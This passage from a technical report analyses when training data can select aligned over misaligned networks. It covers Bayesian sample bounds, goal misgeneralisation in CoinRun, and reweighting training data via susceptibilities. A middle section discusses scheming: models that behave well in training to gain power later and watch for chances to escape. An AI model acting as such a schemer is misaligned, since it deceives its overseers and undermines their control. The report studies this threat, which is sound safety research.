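For strong overlap to have a substantial posterior probability, n must therefore be at least about 2κ ln(1/p)/k. If random outputs and target values both have a typical size of 1, k is about 2. With k = 2, κ = 1 and p = 10^−1000, the minimum is about 2,300 examples.

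This is a hundredth of the earlier 230,000, because the first step treats every network in A as if it fitted the training data perfectly. This gives A an advantage of 1 nat per example over a random network's average loss, instead of 0.01. For classification, Rubin and colleagues replace k with the logarithm of the number of classes. With ten classes and 2κ = 1, overcoming a prior probability of 10^−1000 takes at least roughly 1,000 labels, since each label contributes about 2.3 nats.

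The training answers affect this minimum only through k. Replacing them with random numbers of the same typical size would leave k and the minimum unchanged, but the data would no longer favour the target function. The bound can therefore show that there are too few examples, but meeting it doesn't guarantee that there are enough.

### Estimating the prior probability

Nobody can measure a prior probability p of 10^−1000 by drawing random networks, so Rubin and colleagues bound it using exponential tilting on the overlap. If α is the required overlap, then p is at most e^(−tα) times the prior average of exp(t × overlap), for any positive strength t. They choose the t that gives the smallest bound and call minus the logarithm of that bound the "energy". The minimum sample size is proportional to this energy.

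For a two-layer network, they reduce the calculation to one-dimensional integrals. For other networks, they compare a few arrangements of the neurons that could produce strong overlap, estimate the energy of each and take the lowest. The calculation predicts how the sample size grows with the size of the problem, but not the constant factor.

Their two-layer example has d inputs and N hidden neurons, and the target is a cubic function of one direction in the input space. If the hidden neurons stay as they were under the prior, the energy grows as d³. Alternatively, M of them can specialise by aligning their weights with the target's direction. A random neuron's weight along that direction is typically about 1/√d, so a weight of about 1 is √d standard deviations from the mean and adds about d/2 nats to the energy. M specialised neurons therefore add an amount proportional to Md. The output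 layer must also amplify those neurons, which adds an amount proportional to N/M. The total is lowest when M is about √(N/d), and this minimum grows as √(Nd).

If N and d are both 100, the energy is therefore of order 100 with specialisation and of order one million without it. The specialised arrangement is very improbable, but it is by far the most probable way to get strong overlap. Rubin and colleagues found that the weights of networks drawn from the posterior had nearly the distribution this calculation predicts.

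They applied the method to several kinds of network:

| Network and target | Predicted growth of sample size | Growth without feature learning | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers, cubic | d, if N grows with d | d³ | Experiments agreed |
| Three layers, cubic | d, if both widths grow with d | d³ | Overlap curves for different d coincided when plotted against n/d |
| Attention, cubic | √(context length × d³), for a fixed number of heads | context length × d³ | Experiments agreed on the dependence on context length |
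| Convolutional, linear | d^(3/4), if the number and size of patches and the width grow together | d | Matched an earlier, more detailed theory |
| Two layers, parity of two inputs | √(Nd) | d² | The specialised neuron's weights grew with N as predicted |

An attention layer, the main component of current language models, combines information from different positions in a sequence, and the context length is the number of positions. The agreement across such different networks is good evidence for the scaling, but the experiments were small. The attention layer, for instance, learned from 350 to 1,000 examples. In the two-layer case, Rubin and colleagues also counted learning as begun once the overlap passed 0.1, whereas the bound concerns an overlap near 1.

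The bound is of little use when κ is very small, because the minimum, 2κ ln(1/p)/k, approaches zero however rare the property is. The true requirement can be much larger, since a small κ lets the posterior favour networks that fit the training answers almost exactly without matching the target elsewhere. The same problem can arise under mean-field scaling, a convention that makes both κ and the outputs of random networks smaller as the network widens. Rubin and colleagues conjecture that the bound should use an effective κ of order one in such cases.

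### Rare outputs of wide networks

An error in ln(1/p) causes a proportional error in the sample size, so how we estimate the probability of rare behaviour matters. One common approximation treats a very wide random network as a Gaussian process, meaning that its outputs on any set of inputs are jointly Gaussian, with covariances given by a fixed table called the kernel. Papagiannouli and colleagues show that this approximation works for typical outputs but can greatly overstate the rarity of extreme ones.

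The Gaussian approximation assumes that the network's hidden layers behave typically. In the large-deviation theory, a rare output can instead come from unusual hidden layers. The rate function, which is roughly the negative log-probability per unit of width, is found by choosing the kernel that minimizes the sum of two terms. The first measures how improbable the kernel is, and the second measures how improbable the output is given that kernel.

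They solve a simple case exactly, with one input and one hidden layer of linear units. Suppose the layer has 100 units and we ask for an output 30 times its typical size. The Gaussian approximation gives a negative log probability of 450 nats. Their formula gives about 191, because the most likely way to produce such an output is with a kernel about three and a half times its usual value. The gap widens for larger outputs, because the Gaussian value grows with the square of the output, whereas the true value eventually grows in proportion to the output, and more slowly still in deeper networks.

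The same thing happens after conditioning on data. Papagiannouli and colleagues prove that the posterior favours a different kernel from the fixed one unless all the training targets are zero. The Gaussian approximation leaves out this form of feature learning, in which the hidden layers adapt to the task.

To check the rate function, they drew ten million random networks at each of four widths from 32 to 256. The measured probabilities of extreme outputs moved towards the prediction as the width increased. They also sampled the posterior of a network with 128 hidden units, trained on six points from a step function. The samples clustered around the predicted output with a standard deviation of 0.19, compared with 1.98 under the standard likelihood. But the theory multiplies the loss by the width, so each example counted 128 times, and that alone would make the samples cluster more tightly.

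Because of this multiplication, the theorem doesn't directly give a sample size for ordinary Bayesian learning. But it suggests that sample sizes based on the Gaussian approximation can be too pessimistic when the desired behaviour requires unusual hidden layers. The experiments cover only networks with one hidden layer and a single input, so the size of the correction for realistic networks is unknown.

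### The property must lower the training loss

Data can overcome a low prior probability only if networks with the property have a lower training loss (L_A < L_B). If the losses are equal, the odds depend only on the prior odds and any difference in λ. If L_A is higher, each new example makes the property less likely.

Having a lower loss than ordinary networks may not be enough to make A likely. Suppose again that A has a prior probability of 10^−1000 and a loss 0.01 nats below that of ordinary networks, but that another set of networks, C, has the same low loss and a prior probability of 10^−900. C becomes more probable than the ordinary networks after about 207,000 examples. A also becomes more probable relative to the ordinary networks, but if A and C have the same λ, A stays 10^100 times less probable than C, however many examples of the same kind follow. A developer who wants data to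 select an aligned network therefore needs examples on which aligned networks have a lower loss than the best-fitting unaligned networks.

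## What if the training data cannot tell an aligned network from a misaligned one?

If a misaligned network gives the same answers as an aligned one in every situation that training covers, the two have the same loss, and more data of the same kind will not distinguish them. Their relative probability then depends on the prior.

### Equal likelihoods leave the odds unchanged

Suppose that two sets of weights, A and B, have the same average likelihood. The ratio of likelihoods in the posterior odds formula is then 1, which leaves

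Q(A)/Q(B) = P(A)/P(B)

If the averages stay equal as n grows, the odds keep their prior value. The probability of A can still rise, because the data make networks outside both sets less likely, but it can never exceed P(A)/(P(A) + P(B)).

In the eight-setting network, suppose the task is to copy x1 but every training example is (1, 1) with the answer 1. Three settings get this right: one copies x1, one copies x2 and one computes "x1 or x2". The posterior probability of the network that copies x1 rises from 12.5 per cent to 28 per cent after one example and 33 per cent after three, but no number of these examples raises it above one third. Adding the example (0, 1) with the answer 0 to the first three would raise it to 81 per cent.

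Tests drawn from the same situations as the training data have the same weakness. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues conclude that standard testing and evaluation cannot give enough assurance that widely deployed, generally intelligent systems are safe.

### Equal lowest loss with different surroundings

Two solutions can have the same lowest loss and still not tie in this strict sense, because the average likelihood of a region also depends on the weights around its best setting. If the lowest losses are equal, the nL terms in Watanabe's free energy formula cancel. Ignoring a slowly varying factor, the odds are then

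Q(A)/Q(B) ≈ C · n^(λ_B − λ_A)

where C is a constant that includes the effect of the prior. The solution with the lower local learning coefficient gains as n grows. If A's coefficient is lower by 1/2, a hundred times as many examples multiply its odds by 10. If it is lower by 50, they multiply its odds by 10^100.

This is still slow compared with the effect of a difference in loss, which changes the odds exponentially. If a solution starts out 10^1000 times less likely than another with equal loss, but its λ is lower by 50, it takes 10^20 examples for the two to become equally likely. In the earlier example, where the loss was 0.01 nats lower, it took 230,000. The shift also favours whichever solution is simpler, so if that is the misaligned one, more data of the same kind makes it more likely.

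### Directions that the data leave free

Strict ties are common in weight space, because the weights of a large network can move in many directions without changing any output on the training inputs. To describe the posterior along these directions, Kobialka and colleagues approximate it by a Gaussian near a well-fitting setting of the weights. In each direction, the Gaussian's precision (one divided by its variance) has two parts. A Gaussian prior with variance τ² contributes 1/τ², and the data contribute an amount that depends on how strongly a small move in that direction changes the training outputs.

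If the data add 99/τ² to the precision (the inverse of the variance), the posterior variance is a hundredth of the prior variance. If the move changes no training output, the data add nothing, and the variance stays at its prior value, τ².

Scherlis and Belrose found a simple case in a dataset of handwritten digits. Several pixels were blank in every held-out image, so the input weights for those pixels had no effect on the network's behaviour on those images. If a pixel is also blank in every training image, the posterior for its weights is just the prior. Chance then determines how a network drawn from the posterior responds to a mark on that pixel.

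Many free directions are harmless, because moving along them doesn't change the network's output on any input. For example, if a network multiplies its input by one weight and then by another, its output depends only on the product of the weights. The weights 2 and 2 give the same function as 8 and 1/2, so no data can separate the two pairs. But under a standard Gaussian prior, the first pair has a density about 1.6 trillion times higher, because the squares of its weights add up to 8 instead of 64.25.

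Kobialka and colleagues find a similar effect when a network has several copies of a neuron when one would be enough. The copies can share the neuron's strength in any proportions without changing the function. In a network with one hidden layer and p inputs, near the solutions with the smallest weights, the shares follow a symmetric Dirichlet distribution with parameter (p + 1)/2. With one input and two copies, every split is equally likely. With 99 inputs and two copies, each copy's share is close to a half, with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. Every split fits the data equally well in both cases, so the geometry of the weights and the prior determine how even the split is.

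They also drew up to ten million posterior samples from 10,000 separate runs on small tasks. In larger networks, the distributions of individual weights looked more like the prior, especially in the middle layers, and free directions became more common. The weights were still correlated in complicated ways, so the data still mattered. The theory mostly covers fully connected networks and describes only the area around good solutions.

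The free directions that matter for alignment are those that change behaviour outside training. The Gaussian calculation includes these because it depends only on whether the outputs on the training inputs change. A larger network leaves more to be determined by the prior along these directions, and more examples of the same kind don't help.

### The counting argument for scheming

Carlsmith (2023) asks in *Scheming AIs* whether training could be similarly unable to distinguish schemers, models whose ulterior aim is to gain power later, from other models that would also earn a high reward.

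Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins during a training episode. To do well without scheming, the model needs a fairly specific goal: gold coins in the episode, something that closely tracks them, or the reward itself. A schemer could want paperclips, staples or happiness over all time, since any of these could give it a reason to do well now in order to gain power later. So there are "more" schemers than non-schemers among the models that do well, and other things being equal, we should expect SGD to select a schemer. This argument assumes that scheming would be a good strategy for such a model. Carlsmith regards that as uncertain because, for instance, training might change the model's goals anyway.

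Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument and doesn't fully accept it, because it assumes that SGD is equally likely to select any model. If a town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, someone who prefers Mexican food may still eat at a Mexican restaurant. Carlsmith gives more weight to a "hazy" version of the argument. There seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming and still get a high reward, so without a good reason to think training will avoid them all, we should take the possibility of scheming seriously and give it substantial weight. Overall, Carlsmith estimates the chance of scheming at about 25 per cent for a goal-directed model that is somewhat above human level, understands its situation, and was trained with standard methods on long, varied tasks.

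Carlsmith also explains how a correct count of goals can still be misleading. Suppose there are 2^100 schemer-like goals for each goal that isn't schemer-like. If each step of gradient descent can halve the set of remaining goals, 100 steps are enough to overcome those odds, and a very large training run may have more than a million steps. In this report's units, 2^100 is a deficit of only 69 nats.

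But those steps help only if something in training favours non-schemers. If schemers and non-schemers have exactly the same loss, more training never reduces the deficit, whether it is 69 nats or 69 million. Carlsmith's main candidate for breaking the tie is the extra reasoning a schemer has to do, such as working out that good behaviour serves its long-term goal and checking for chances to escape. If this raised its loss by 0.00001 nats per example, about 7 million examples would make up the 69 nats. Carlsmith thinks developers could increase this effect on loss, for example by putting models under time pressure, but says it might be too small to matter compared with other influences on training.

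### The overfitting objection

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the same reasoning wrongly predicts that SGD will select networks that overfit. Such networks can do almost anything on inputs outside their training set, so there are "more" of them than networks that generalise. Belrose and Pope's counterexample is the four-digit addition network. The reasoning also implies that wider networks should generalise worse, since they can express more functions, but they usually generalise better.

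Belrose and Pope cite experiments by Tom Goldstein and colleagues showing that networks can represent the badly generalising functions. Goldstein's team added a term to the loss that rewarded a network for failing on held-out data. These "poisoned" networks got nearly every training example right but were correct less than 53 per cent of the time on test data, where guessing gives 50 per cent. Ordinary SGD reached 98.5 per cent, even though many bad solutions lay close to its path.

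Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every outcome when we know of no reason to favour one. As with the random chords, its results depend on how we divide up the outcomes. They add that goals are especially unsuitable for counting because, in their view, a network learns patterns of behaviour, and a "goal" is a description that people apply to those patterns afterwards. Without the counting argument, they see little reason to expect scheming and put its probability at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less.

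Carlsmith replied that the hazy argument would indeed have led us to give overfitting substantial weight, and that this would have been reasonable before anyone had checked whether networks generalise. We now know that they do, so SGD has some helpful bias, but this counts against scheming only if the same bias disfavours schemers. A schemer pursues the same goal in training and afterwards, so it isn't obviously comparable to a network that memorises its examples. A bias towards simplicity might even favour schemers, because they can have very simple goals, although Carlsmith thinks the disadvantage of their extra reasoning probably matters more.

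Belrose and Pope name biases that would disfavour schemers. They argue that deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would struggle with long chains of if-then reasoning. Networks also tend to learn functions whose outputs change little as their inputs change, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour sharply when it sees subtle signs that it could escape. The first point is weaker for models that reason in writing before they answer, since they can spread a long chain over many steps. The second is more promising, but Belrose and Pope give it only a sentence or two and don't measure how strongly it would count against scheming.

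### Which measure does training respect?

Much of the dispute is about what to count. Carlsmith says in a footnote that "count" loosely means a measure, a rule that assigns a size to each set of possibilities. Different measures give different answers, and each needs its own evidence that training follows it.

| Measure | Prediction for the addition network | Evidence that training follows it |
|---|---|---|
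| Functions that fit the data, all equal | Fails on most new sums | Contradicted, since such networks generalise |
| Goals that earn high reward, all equal | None | None offered |
| Programs, with shorter ones weighted more | Generalises, if correct addition is the shortest program that fits | Indirect: networks tend to favour simple functions |
| Weight settings, weighted by the initialisation | Generalises, if correct addition fills more weight space than its rivals | Partial |

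The overfitting objection defeats the first measure. Several defenders of counting arguments, including the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, answered that they had always meant to count programs or settings of the weights, not functions. Simple functions then get a larger share because more programs or settings produce them. On this view, the same measure can predict both that networks generalise and that they scheme.

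One commenter on the Belrose and Pope essay illustrated this with two specifications. "The goal is" is shorter than "the goal is helpfulness", and if the random bits that follow fill in the goal, the shorter text covers a huge number of goals. Counting and simplicity then amount to the same argument. But this example describes a program with a separate slot for its goal. Belrose and Pope doubt that training produces one, because keeping a network ready to pursue any goal takes up capacity that it could use for the task. They also object that the best-known prior over programs, Solomonoff induction, is a theoretical ideal that no computer can run and that looks nothing like a neural network.

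Weight volume is the best founded of the four, because P(A) measures it and the posterior odds in a tie are exactly the ratio of prior volumes. Scherlis and Belrose also provide some direct evidence. They trained an ordinary image classifier with 3.4 million weights and a poisoned version of it. By the end of training, the region of weights that behaved like the poisoned network was smaller than the region that behaved like the ordinary one. It had been larger for much of the run, but became smaller at around 30,000 steps, when the poisoned network began to overfit. This fits the volume hypothesis, which is that training mostly finds the kinds of low-loss networks that fill more of weight space.

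However, that experiment measured the regions around two particular networks, not the total volume of all networks that overfit. Nobody in the exchange offered a comparable estimate for schemers. Whether schemers fill more or less weight space than aligned networks is an empirical question. Listing many possible goals doesn't settle it, because each goal might correspond to a great many weight settings or hardly any.

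The later forum post about random chords takes a middle position, which its author defended in the comments with an example from biology. Of all the DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse, very few would give it legs. Yet evolution has produced many intelligent animals with legs, because legs were useful in the conditions under which those animals evolved. We don't know how hard it is to build a training process that selects for harmlessness as reliably. That uncertainty is a good reason to distrust extreme probabilities, including both a near-certainty of scheming and the 0.1 per cent.

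### A tie in a video game

In a well-known example from a game called CoinRun, training resolved a tie the wrong way. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to play the game by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward. The agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward in every level.

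The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, which is when an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but appears to pursue a goal its developers did not intend.

"Go to the wall" would also have earned full reward in training. To separate it from "go right", Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going. But the critic, a second component used in training to estimate how much reward lies ahead, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to those values. So the two components learned different substitutes for the coin from the same training.

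In another of their experiments, the agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When they offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. The training data did not determine whether colour or shape mattered, so whether this choice was wrong depends entirely on what the developer intended.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the main experiment in *CoinRun* and measured how often an agent gets the coin by accident. Their trained agent collected it in 59.1 per cent of 50,000 test levels. A simple program that only moved or jumped to the right collected it in 55.5 per cent, so the trained agent's small advantage may come only from avoiding monsters and holes.

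### Breaking the tie

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Doing this in just 2 per cent of levels made agents pursue the coin much more often, and higher shares helped more. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that varying the coin's position within a narrow range can be enough. Agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20 per cent of a level learned to collect them anywhere in the level.

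Some other environments needed more levels that separated the intended goal from its stand-in. Langosco and colleagues trained agents in mazes with the cheese placed somewhere in a region near the top right corner, and found that the agents kept heading for the corner until that region was quite large. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, built three similar games and varied the share of separating levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. With standard training, agents in two of the games pursued the wrong goal until the share reached about 10 per cent. In the third, about 1 per cent was enough. They note that the CoinRun experiments did not test any share between zero and 2 per cent.

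A posterior would eventually favour the intended goal if any fraction of the examples, however small, separated the two goals in its favour. If that fraction is α and each such example favours the intended goal by Δ nats, the log odds grow by αΔ per example on average, so halving α only doubles the number of examples needed. Reward in a game isn't a log-likelihood, so this is only an analogy for the agents' training, which lacked examples that separate the two goals.

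Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a result that helps explain the threshold. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and training stops at any policy whose average reward is within ε of the best possible. An agent that pursues the wrong goal loses reward only in the fraction α of levels that distinguish the two goals, so it loses at most α on average. If α is no larger than ε, training can stop at such an agent, though the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will. Training for much longer made agents slightly more robust in one of the games.

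They had more success with methods that look for levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score and train on those more often. In the game where the cheese was usually in the corner, all of these methods worked when 1 per cent of levels distinguished the goals. The strongest version worked at every non-zero share they tried, but it needed the exact best possible score. In the most complex game, methods that had to estimate that score could do worse than standard training.

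Armstrong and colleagues used human feedback instead. Their agent explored 50 of the new levels without any reward, and a proprietary algorithm produced two candidate reward functions, which corresponded to reaching the right-hand end and getting the coin. A person then chose between two pictures. This one bit of information was enough because the algorithm had already reduced the possibilities to two. After further training on the chosen function, the agent collected 71.7 per cent of the coins. Their title uses the word "solving", but the agent still missed more than a quarter of the coins.

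In a later discussion of the Belrose and Pope essay, one reviewer cited the 2 per cent result as evidence against counting arguments. The agents didn't learn any of the astronomical number of strange rules that would fit the randomised levels without amounting to "get the coin". This is good evidence against counting all functions equally, but it is weaker evidence about scheming because, as another commenter pointed out, CoinRun agents are far too simple to scheme. A level with the coin in the middle shows whether an agent has learned "get the coin" or "go right" because the agent has no reason to hide which one it has learned. A schemer that recognised the level as part of its training would collect the coin, so the level would not distinguish it from an aligned network.

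## Can training data be reweighted so that the wanted solution wins?

More data of the same kind cannot separate two networks that do equally well on it, but developers can also change which data they use. They can add examples, drop them, or give some more weight than others. Each of these choices alters the likelihood, which multiplies the prior. To make them deliberately, a developer needs to know how each example affects the property they want.

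### How the posterior responds to a change in the data

Suppose each training example i has a weight ρ_i, so that the posterior is proportional to P(w) · exp(−Σ ρ_i ℓ_i(w)), where ℓ_i(w) is the loss on example i. If every weight is 1, this is the ordinary posterior. A weight of 2 has the same effect as including the example twice.

Let φ(w) be any measured quantity. If we raise ρ_i slightly, posterior probability moves away from settings with a high loss on example i. The average of φ falls if those settings also tend to have a high φ, and rises if they tend to have a low one. Differentiating the average gives the exact rate:

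∂E_Q[φ]/∂ρ_i = −(E_Q[φℓ_i] − E_Q[φ] E_Q[ℓ_i]) = −Cov_Q(φ, ℓ_i)

The first term comes from the exponential and the second from the rescaling constant Z. Physicists call such a rate of response a susceptibility, such as how strongly a material magnetises in a weak field. Elliott and Murfet (2026) give the derivation for neural networks in *Susceptibilities and Patterning*. In their version, raising one example's share of the data lowers the others' shares, so they subtract the average loss from ℓ_i. In both versions, the covariance comes from the posterior for the original data, so we can find out how the posterior would respond without changing the data.

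In the eight-setting network, let φ be 1 for the setting that copies x1 and 0 for the others. The average of φ is then that setting's posterior probability, 0.844. The susceptibilities are 0.116 for the example (1, 0), 0.193 for (0, 1) and 0.097 for (1, 1). The example (0, 1) has the largest effect because it is the only one that the strongest rival, "x1 or x2", gets wrong. Raising the weight of (0, 1) from 1 to 1.1 should increase the probability to 0.863, and the true figure is 0.861. The prediction is inaccurate for larger changes. Doubling the weight should give a probability of 1.04, which is impossible, and the true figure is 0.93.

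Nobody can list all the settings of a real network, so researchers estimate the covariance by Langevin sampling. They start from the trained weights and add a pull that keeps the samples nearby. At each step they record φ and the loss on each example, so the same samples serve for all of them.

Baker, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied this to a 3-million-parameter language model in *Structural Inference*, using a separate φ for each of several parts of the network. The pattern of responses separated parts with different functions. In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Murfet and colleagues grouped tokens by their susceptibilities in the larger Pythia-14M and found 510 interpretable clusters. Half of them matched features found by sparse autoencoders, a different tool for finding structure inside networks. This is reasonable evidence that the covariances reflect something about how a network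 computes its answers.

### Running the calculation backwards

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, use susceptibilities to choose the data. They arrange them in a matrix χ, with one row for each measured quantity and one column for each example or kind of example. If dh lists small changes in the data and dμ lists the resulting changes in the averages, then, up to a constant factor,

dμ = χ dh

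Patterning starts with the wanted dμ and solves for dh. There are usually far more examples than measured quantities, so many choices of dh would work. The Moore–Penrose pseudoinverse, χ⁺, gives the one with the smallest sum of squares, dh = χ⁺ dμ. To raise the probability of copying x1 by 0.02 in the eight-setting network, patterning increases the three examples' weights by 0.039, 0.064 and 0.032, in proportion to their susceptibilities. The probability actually rises by 0.019.

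Reweighting cannot reach some targets. The settings (0, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 0) both always output 0, so no weighting of any examples can change their relative probability. Targets that are nearly unreachable are also a problem, because the pseudoinverse divides by the strength of the response. Dividing by a weak response produces large changes in the data and magnifies any error in χ. Elliott and Murfet recommend cutting off or damping the weakest responses.

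### Two rules for matching brackets

Wang and Murfet tested patterning on a task where two rules fit the training data perfectly. They trained small transformers to classify sequences of up to 40 round brackets as correctly nested or not. One rule, Nested, accepts only correctly nested sequences. The other, Equal-Count, accepts any sequence with as many opening as closing brackets. The rules give different answers only for sequences such as "())(", which have equal counts but are incorrectly nested, and the training data contained none of these.

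The omitted sequences served as the held-out test. A network that follows Nested rejects them and scores close to 1, whereas one that follows Equal-Count accepts them and scores close to 0. When Wang and Murfet trained 100 networks on the original data, most learned Equal-Count, and the average score was 0.310.

The two rules have the same training loss, so the free energy formula separates them only by λ, the local learning coefficient. Wang and Murfet therefore looked for data that would raise λ for one rule relative to the other. For each rule, they set φ to the excess loss near a network that follows the rule, which is proportional to the usual estimate of λ. Under simplifying assumptions, the pseudoinverse weights each example by the difference between its two susceptibilities.

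To find those differences, they measured 1,024 training sequences on 30 trained networks and compared the three networks that scored highest on the held-out test with the three that scored lowest. Two kinds of sequence stood out:

- "Almost nested" sequences are correctly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end, as in "(())))".
- "Almost equal" sequences have two more brackets of one type than of the other. If one counts up for each opening bracket and down for each closing one, the running total also tends to be below zero.

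Both rules reject all of these sequences, so adding them leaves the two rules with equal loss. Wang and Murfet generated about 18,300 almost nested sequences and put two copies of each into the training data in place of other incorrect sequences. For a second dataset, they generated 19,000 almost equal sequences and used four copies of each. They then trained 100 networks on each dataset, with ten random initialisations and ten orderings of the data.

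| Training data | Estimated λ of Nested networks | Estimated λ of Equal-Count networks | Average held-out score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Baseline | Baseline | 0.310 |
| More almost nested sequences | Much higher | About the same | 0.004 |
| More almost equal sequences | Much lower | Slightly lower | 0.497 |

As planned, the almost nested data made Nested more complex by this measure, and all 100 networks learned Equal-Count. The almost equal data moved the average in the intended direction, but for an unexpected reason. Wang and Murfet had expected these sequences to raise λ for Equal-Count. Instead, the estimates fell for both rules, and much further for Nested. They suggest that the change in the data may have been too large for the linear approximation to hold.

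The experiment shows that examples on which two solutions agree can still affect which one training finds. But training was much easier to steer towards the wrong rule than the right one. Wang and Murfet attribute this to rarity, since random sampling produces about seven almost equal sequences for every almost nested one, and adding more of a common kind has less effect. They compared the new datasets only with the original, so we don't know how well a simpler choice of extra sequences would have done.

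The explanation in terms of λ may be wrong, because reweighting can leave λ unchanged. Suppose a network minimises the loss on every example separately. If no example's weight changes by more than a factor of ten, the excess loss around that network doesn't change by more than a factor of ten either. Such a change alters the volume of good settings by a constant factor but leaves λ the same. For example, a² + b² and 10a² + b² both have λ = 1, although the second has a smaller volume of good settings. The estimates in the table come from sampling at a finite scale, where they can pick up such differences. So reweighting may have multiplied the odds by a fixed factor, whereas the effect of a true change in λ would keep growing with n.

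### Promoting and suppressing a circuit

Wang and Murfet's other main experiment used the same 3-million-parameter language model as Baker and colleagues. During training, such models usually develop an induction circuit, a group of attention heads that continues repeated text. If "the cat" appeared earlier in the text and "the" appears again, the circuit raises the probability of "cat".

In the susceptibility matrix for the model's 16 heads, the second-strongest pattern of joint variation links this circuit to repeated sequences in the text. According to the pseudoinverse, changing the weight of the tokens that score strongly on that pattern should therefore promote or suppress the circuit. Wang and Murfet multiplied the loss on these tokens by 0, 1, 2 or 4, used intermediate values for tokens that scored less strongly, and trained four networks from different random seeds at each setting.

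With a weight of 0, the circuit barely formed. With weights of 2 and 4, it formed earlier and copied more strongly. Networks trained with the normal weight of 1 usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while those trained with a weight of 4 often had three. Every weight other than 1 raised the loss on ordinary text.

The susceptibilities identified which tokens were relevant to learning to continue repeated text. This is more useful than the unsurprising result that a network doesn't learn to do so when nothing rewards it. Calculating the susceptibilities took about 500 times as much compute as training the original model. Wang and Murfet expect this ratio to fall for larger models, because the compute needed for training grows faster with model size than the compute needed for measuring susceptibilities.

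### A reward model with nine billion parameters

*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) applied the method to a much larger network, a reward model built from Gemma 2 9B. A reward model learns from pairs of answers to predict which one people prefer, and developers then train chatbots to score well on it. Reward models tend to favour long and heavily formatted answers even when shorter, plainer ones are better.

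The researchers measured this bias with a benchmark called RM-Bench. In its Easy comparisons, the better answer is longer or more formatted, and in its Hard comparisons, the worse answer is. They used the losses on different parts of the benchmark as their φ, and aimed to raise the loss on Easy and lower it on Hard. The method then weighted each of 74,508 training pairs, and they retrained the model. One version used three measurements, and a finer one used fifteen, with separate ones for each subject area.

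| Accuracy, per cent | Original data | Three measurements | Fifteen measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard comparisons | 42.4 | 56.6 | 52.6 |
| Easy comparisons | 87.6 | 73.6 | 82.0 |
| RM-Bench overall | 66.9 | 66.4 | 68.6 |
| Easy comparisons on safety prompts that deserve an answer | 96.3 | 52.2 | 94.6 |
| RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark | 77.4 | 76.0 | 73.1 |

With three measurements, the gain on Hard came with an almost equal loss on Easy. The model also lost 44 percentage points on the Easy comparisons for prompts that sound risky but deserve an answer. Wang and colleagues traced most of this drop to 2,112 training pairs in which people had preferred a full answer to a short refusal. The method had given these pairs low weights, partly because the preferred answers were long. Restoring their weights to 1 reduced the drop to 13 points and left the gain on Hard intact.

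The reweighting did more than penalise length, since a version based on length alone performed far worse. But developers of a real system would have to know which side effects to look for, whereas this benchmark happened to report the damaged category separately. The finer target protected that category but did worse on RewardBench 2.

These changes were far outside the range where the linear approximation is reliable. The predicted changes in the losses were about as large as the losses themselves, and in the three-measurement version about 5 per cent of pairs received negative weights. Wang and colleagues swapped the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs, which goes beyond reweighting. They say the theory gives the direction of the change, and they treat its usefulness for changes this large as an experimental finding.

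Computing the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on high-end graphics processors, but the weights could be reused. Those weights raised accuracy on Hard by 16.0 points in the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 and by 13.6 points in the 27-billion-parameter version. In Llama 3.1 8B, a model from a different family, they raised it by only 2.8 points.

### What patterning requires

In the bracket experiment, Wang and Murfet needed trained networks that followed each rule and a test to distinguish them. To apply the method the same way to alignment, a developer would need an aligned network, a misaligned one and a reliable way to tell which was which. The reward-model experiment didn't need both solutions, but it needed a benchmark that already measured the fault.

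Local sampling is also limited to weights near the networks the developer starts from, so it gives no information about a third kind of solution that nobody has found yet. Changing the data to disfavour one misaligned solution could make another more likely.

The method also assumes that SGD favours the same solutions as the posterior. Wang and Murfet describe this as a hypothesis and count their results as evidence for it, since SGD moved in the predicted directions. Elliott and Murfet add that the theory treats the trained weights as a minimum of the loss, whereas real training only gets close to one.

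### Examples that separate the goals

A more direct approach is to add examples on which the wanted solution has a lower loss. In the bracket task, these would be sequences like "())(", labelled as incorrect. If an Equal-Count network and a Nested network both put probability 0.9 on their answers, the Equal-Count network's loss is ln 9, or 2.2 nats, higher on each such sequence. A hundred of them would shift the log odds by 220 nats towards the Nested network. Patterning is of interest mainly when nobody can supply such examples or label them correctly.

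*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) works out what separating examples do in reinforcement learning. It replaces the loss with regret, the amount by which an agent's expected reward falls short of the best possible, and proves a version of the free energy formula for regret. The proof requires, among other things, that no sequence of actions can earn more than the best expected reward from its starting point. This holds, for example, if actions have no random effects and the network can represent an optimal agent.

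According to their formula, a simple agent with higher regret can be more probable than a complex one with lower regret until the number of episodes, n, reaches a critical value:

n / ln n = (difference in λ) / (difference in regret)

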